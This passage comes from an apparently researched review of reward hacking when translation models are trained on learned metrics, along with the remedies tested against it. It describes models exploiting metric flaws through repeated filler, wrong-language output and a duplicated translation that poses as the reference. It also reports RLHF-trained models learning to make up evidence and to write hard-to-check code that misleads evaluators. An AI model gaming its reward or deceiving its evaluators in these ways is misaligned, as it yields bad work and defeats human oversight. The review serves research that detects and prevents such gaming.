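The failure concerns a rare subset of translations, those with long sources. Pang and colleagues had at least 140 of these for every 3,000 steps, in which the translator processes roughly 12 million tokens. If each had 200 tokens, 140 of them would make up about 0.2% of that text. The experiment included no human evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the other translations became better or worse.

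An earlier study suggests that the translations may have improved. Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, also trained translation models on BLEURT and had people compare the outputs in pairs. The translations tended to convey the meaning better and more completely than the baseline's, even though BLEU fell for three of the four language pairs. A fall in BLEU alone is therefore poor evidence of gaming. In the Chinese–English experiment, the spread of ellipses and the nonsensical examples are stronger evidence than the 2.1-point drop in BLEU.

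### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

An independent test found a much larger failure of BLEURT. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in six language directions, using several metrics in turn. They used minimum risk training, a method related to reinforcement learning. The model generates candidate translations, here 12 per sentence, and training shifts probability toward those with the best scores. COMET, like BLEURT, is a neural metric trained on human ratings. When they trained on BLEURT and stopped at its highest value, the scores had changed as follows:

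| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | fell below zero |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | fell below zero |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

The English–German translation model produced the same clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. It produced a slightly different version for another 386, so the two texts made up 36% of the output. BLEURT scored the hotel review at 0.87 when the reference was "123" and at 0.90 when it was "a".

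Yan and colleagues trace the text to the translator's training data, which contain many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy for it to produce. The reviews cannot be the whole explanation, because German-to-English training used the same parallel corpus and did not collapse. BLEURT must also have judged German text less reliably than English.

These results strengthen the case against BLEURT in two ways that the German–English experiment could not. The failure affected a large part of an ordinary test set and is clear without human evaluation, since one hotel review cannot translate hundreds of different sentences. BLEURT also gave the bad text high scores, whereas Pang and colleagues had shown only that it failed to lower them. However, Yan and colleagues found stable scores for German to English, the direction Pang and colleagues had studied. The two findings are compatible, because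 a problem confined to very long sentences would barely affect averages over a test set.

Training on COMET caused no such collapse in any of the six directions, even though a single string can score well on COMET as the translation of many different sentences. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for such a string by replacing one token at a time with whichever token most improved the average score. They found a mix of scripts and symbols that scores 79.1 as the Japanese translation of every sentence in a test set, compared with 71.4 for the translations of M2M100, a general translation model. A model trained on human text would almost never write this string by chance, so reinforcement learning would be unlikely to find it.

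## Remedies proposed in the paper and tested since

Pang and colleagues discuss two kinds of remedy, those that keep the generator close to text the reward function can score reliably and those that repair the reward function. The only remedy they tested was varying the KL coefficient β, so most of the evidence comes from later work.

### What the KL penalty can do

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, and the best generator under the penalized objective has a simple formula. For a single input, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the maximum likelihood model gives to output $y$, and define

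$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log p(y) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes the terms with $p(y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$J = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting model with each probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled.

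Suppose that outputs with some bad pattern get a reward 0.5 higher than all other outputs. At the optimum, the odds of the pattern are $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times what they were before training:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share, if 0.1% at the start | Final share, if one in a million at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 96% | 2.2% |
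| 0.03 | 17 million | 99.99% | 95% |

The change is abrupt, and rarity gives little protection. A pattern that starts at 0.1% takes over half the outputs once β falls to 0.072. For a pattern a thousand times rarer, the threshold is 0.036, only half as high. (In practice a very rare pattern may never come up in the samples, in which case training can't reinforce it.)

The penalty also holds back good text. A rare but excellent translation with the same advantage of 0.5 would reach only 0.7% at β = 0.25. Pang and colleagues cite a related 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that, for a given KL divergence from the starting model, a larger coefficient did not give a higher true reward and only changed how fast training reached that divergence. Choosing β well therefore requires an evaluator other than the learned reward, and if a good one existed, developers might train on it instead.

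### Repetition at every coefficient

The study compares KL coefficients only in its BLEURT experiment. Pang and colleagues plotted two runs at β = 0.03, one at 0.05 and one at 0.1. Even at 0.1, repetition in translations of long sentences rose well above the 12% in the reference translations. He He used this plot in a workshop talk to show that KL regularization "may not always work".

The formula suggests that these runs failed for a different reason than the one in the table. Heavily repetitive translations scored only 0.4 points higher than the others, or 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That advantage would raise the odds of repetition by 14% at β = 0.03 and by 4% at β = 0.1. Unless repetition raised BLEURT scores much more among translations of the same sentence than these averages show, maximizing the penalized objective would not have produced the repetition. It was more likely a side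 effect of training on mostly shorter sentences. The penalty is an average over all training inputs, so drift on a few long ones barely raises it.

Pang and colleagues' main objection to the penalty is that the maximum likelihood model may itself be poor. Some tasks, such as story generation, have few good references to learn from. Even with plenty of references, maximum likelihood models often give high probability to repetitive text or translations that are far too short. The penalty then pulls the generator toward the faults it should prevent.

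Pang and colleagues also suggest a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from the references. The generator trains to earn reward and to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as references. Three quarters of the translations contain an ellipsis, which a classifier would quickly learn to detect. But this kind of training is hard to get working for text, and they only hypothesize that it would remove the most obvious failures.

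Another option is to train the generator only on existing demonstrations, without sampling new outputs. The generator then has fewer chances to exploit errors in the reward function, but also fewer to improve on the demonstrations.

### Labeling what the generator writes now

The most direct fix is to have people annotate the generator's latest outputs, retrain the reward function on them, and repeat. If the translation model starts to fill its output with ellipses, annotators will mark many misplaced ellipses as errors in the next batch. Pang and colleagues call this approach successful so far, provided that money is not a constraint. Translation would need bilingual or professional annotators in every round.

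It also relies on the annotators being right. If their views are unrepresentative, further rounds may amplify the bias, and Pang and colleagues suggest writing down explicit principles for that case. They also mention that robots can learn to fool human evaluators. In a well-known example, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. Pang and colleagues wrote that the equivalent for text was unclear.

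*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen, He He, who also worked on the 2023 study, and others, tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the earlier study examines. People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned, for instance, to make up evidence and to write code that was harder to check. These mistaken approvals are systematic annotation errors, like those in the 2023 study's Sudoku experiments, except that the training itself causes them. Annotating more outputs under the same time limits would not remove them.

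A cheaper way to get fresh labels is to use a stronger model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RIVAL* for Chinese–English translation of video subtitles. They trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters to prefer translations by GPT-4o over those by the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. It picked GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time. When they trained the smaller model on this fixed reward, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose for a while and then fell. The model had begun to add things that were not in the source. The Sudoku pattern of near-perfect accuracy followed by gaming therefore also occurs with models more than 100,000 times larger.

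RIVAL then alternates between the two models. After each round, the current translator produces new translations, and the reward model retrains to rank GPT-4o's above them. It also sees some outputs from earlier rounds, so that it does not forget old faults. GPT-4o scored the accuracy of the subtitles as follows:

| Translator | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 |
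| After round 1 (reward model not yet updated) | 2.69 |
| After round 2 | 3.28 |
| After round 3 | 3.06 |

Updating the reward model once helped a lot, but updating it again made the subtitles less accurate. Li and colleagues think comparisons alone leave the translator too much freedom. On news translation, they had the reward model predict BLEU as well, and the scores then improved in every round. After the third round, the Chinese–English translator reached a BLEU of 33.4, compared with 32.2 for fine-tuning.

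RIVAL is closer to the discriminator than to repeated annotation, because no person reviews the new translations. The reward model learns to prefer GPT-4o's version whether or not it is better, so it would penalize a translator that surpassed GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the subtitles, which probably favors any translator that has learned to sound like GPT-4o.

### A stronger reward for each word

The MQM experiment used a weak reward function. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with a much better one in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. Their reward came from xCOMET, a leading metric that marks translation errors as minor, major or critical. Each correct word earned 8 points, and words in minor, major and critical errors earned 4, 2 and 1.

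This time the translations improved. For English to German, BLEURT rose from 76.4 after ordinary fine-tuning to 77.6, and COMET from 87.2 to 88.3, while BLEU fell from 43.1 to 42.6. Two professional translators rated 200 outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave an average of 66.9, compared with 64.5 for fine-tuning, and the other gave 56.1, compared with 54.2. The gain is modest, and rewarding the whole sentence with a single xCOMET score worked about as well on these short texts. On longer ones, rewarding each word was better by 2.3 points.

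Ramos and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme for English to French, with 1 point for a correct word and −1 for any error. Like the labels in the MQM experiment, this scheme ignores severity. It reached a BLEURT of 74.2, slightly below fine-tuning (74.4) and further below the graded scheme (75.6). Ignoring severity may therefore explain why a word-level reward brings no improvement, but it hardly explains the large number of ellipses.

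These results are also some evidence against the idea that summing rewards caused the ellipses. The graded scheme gives even wrong words some reward, so longer translations can get a higher total, yet Ramos and colleagues report no widespread filler. They say that PPO restrains the bias toward length by limiting the size of each update, and a better reward function presumably helped too. It is unclear why, for English to French, chrF, which measures character overlap with the reference, fell from 67.6 to 60.1 while every other metric rose. They did not have people rate the French translations.

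### Rules against known failures

xCOMET compared the translations with references. Many languages have few references, so researchers have turned to quality estimation, which scores a translation from the source text alone. The reward function then has less to go on. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, give an example in which the source is a Chinese heading. (This is Zhiwei He's group in Shanghai, not He He's.) The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that went on to invent five rules scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

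He and colleagues trained by selection. The translator wrote eight candidates for each source, the quality estimation model picked one, and the translator trained on it. In three of four settings, BLEURT at some point fell while the reward rose. The worst case was NLLB, a multilingual translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on translation between Ukrainian and English or Czech:

| NLLB, average over four directions | BLEURT | COMET |
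|---|---|---|
| Before | 59.4 | 71.2 |
| Trained on quality estimation | 41.4 | 73.6 |
| Trained on quality estimation with rules | 65.9 | 79.3 |

The rules exclude any candidate that is in the wrong language or whose length is out of proportion to the source. Adding them turned a collapse into a clear improvement. The middle row also shows how easy it is to miss gaming, since anyone who had evaluated with COMET alone would have reported a success. COMET went up because it is closely related to the quality estimation model that served as the reward, and it probably also fails to penalize text in the wrong language.

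Professional translators judged the outputs of the model trained with rules to be at least as good as the earlier outputs in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. But this test used a different model, Llama 2, and languages with plenty of data, so it does not confirm that the rules repaired the collapsed system. The rules also cannot catch hallucinations, according to He and colleagues, because these may have the right length and language.

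They also found that feedback training no longer helped when they replaced NLLB's pretrained parameters with random ones and trained the model on 80 million sentence pairs. Pang and colleagues' translation models in the MQM experiment were not pretrained either, so even a better reward might not have improved them much.

### The same holes in 2026

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that newer quality estimation models still have these faults. They used MetricX-24 as the reward, the best metric in a 2024 competition, which scores translations from −25 to 0. For an English sentence to be translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase.

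MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference translation, which is appended to its input. A small model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice in every output, so that the second copy took the place of the reference and matched the first perfectly.

Liu and colleagues combined three components into one reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,}\\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y) + 20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

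Here $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX-24 score and $r_{\text{wa}}$ measures word alignment, using a separate model that matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. The alignment score is $r_{\text{wa}} = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of translated words that have a match and $R$ is the share of source words that have one. Invented content lowers $P$, and omissions lower $R$.

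They trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on different versions of this reward. SpBLEU is a variant of BLEU suited to many languages, given here for translation out of the main test languages:

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| Quality estimation only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
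| With language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| With language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| (Reference translations) | 0% | 62 | |

With the language check alone, the model padded its translations, so its spBLEU score fell below its level before training. Only the full reward improved the model. In blind comparisons, human judges preferred the new translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese (34% were ties) and 51% for English to Kannada (39% were ties).

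This work supports Pang and colleagues' guess that a model kept from using one loophole would find another. The repair itself created a new loophole, because word alignment gives high scores to words copied straight from the source, which can teach the model to mix languages. Liu and colleagues had to add a detector that removes such passages before scoring. Rules like these work well, but someone has to see each failure before writing a rule for it.

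### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

More general methods try to stop a reward from depending on irrelevant features in the first place. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties to the training data, meaning pairs of equally good responses that differ only in some irrelevant feature. The label names either response as the winner with equal probability. If $m$ is the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly gives to the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

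$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. A tie on which the model is already indifferent therefore teaches it nothing. Moya and colleagues pick the ties with the largest $|m|$, where the model's preference is most mistaken.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the age of the building correlated with quality in the training data. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations. On hotels, 500 selected ties gave an accuracy of 92.1%, against 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On emojis, the selected ties gave 68.4% and the random ones 59.3%. These are large gains, but the researchers knew the irrelevant features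 because they had planted them. Someone would have had to suspect ellipses before making ties for the MQM experiment.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without such knowledge. Their reward model splits its internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one. Training pushes anything that helps predict the annotators' preferences out of the other part. They report better results after reinforcement learning on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. However, the method separates relevant from irrelevant features by whether they predict the labels. In the Sudoku data with annotation errors, a final 7 predicted the label "valid" perfectly, so this method would probably have kept that feature.

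Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that progress is slowed because researchers working on evaluation metrics and those working on reward models repeat each other's mistakes. In his sample, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. He also ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a test designed for reward models, which asks for the better of two translations of similar quality. For English to Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. The older metric is not a general substitute, though, because it was right 59% of the time when translations were into English from either German or Chinese, compared with 71% and 77% for GPT-4o.

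The wrong-language problem only partly fits his argument. Liu and colleagues cite the 2024 work by He and colleagues, so they knew of the fault before they found it again in a newer metric. The fault more likely survived because developers test metrics on translation competition entries, which are hardly ever in the wrong language.
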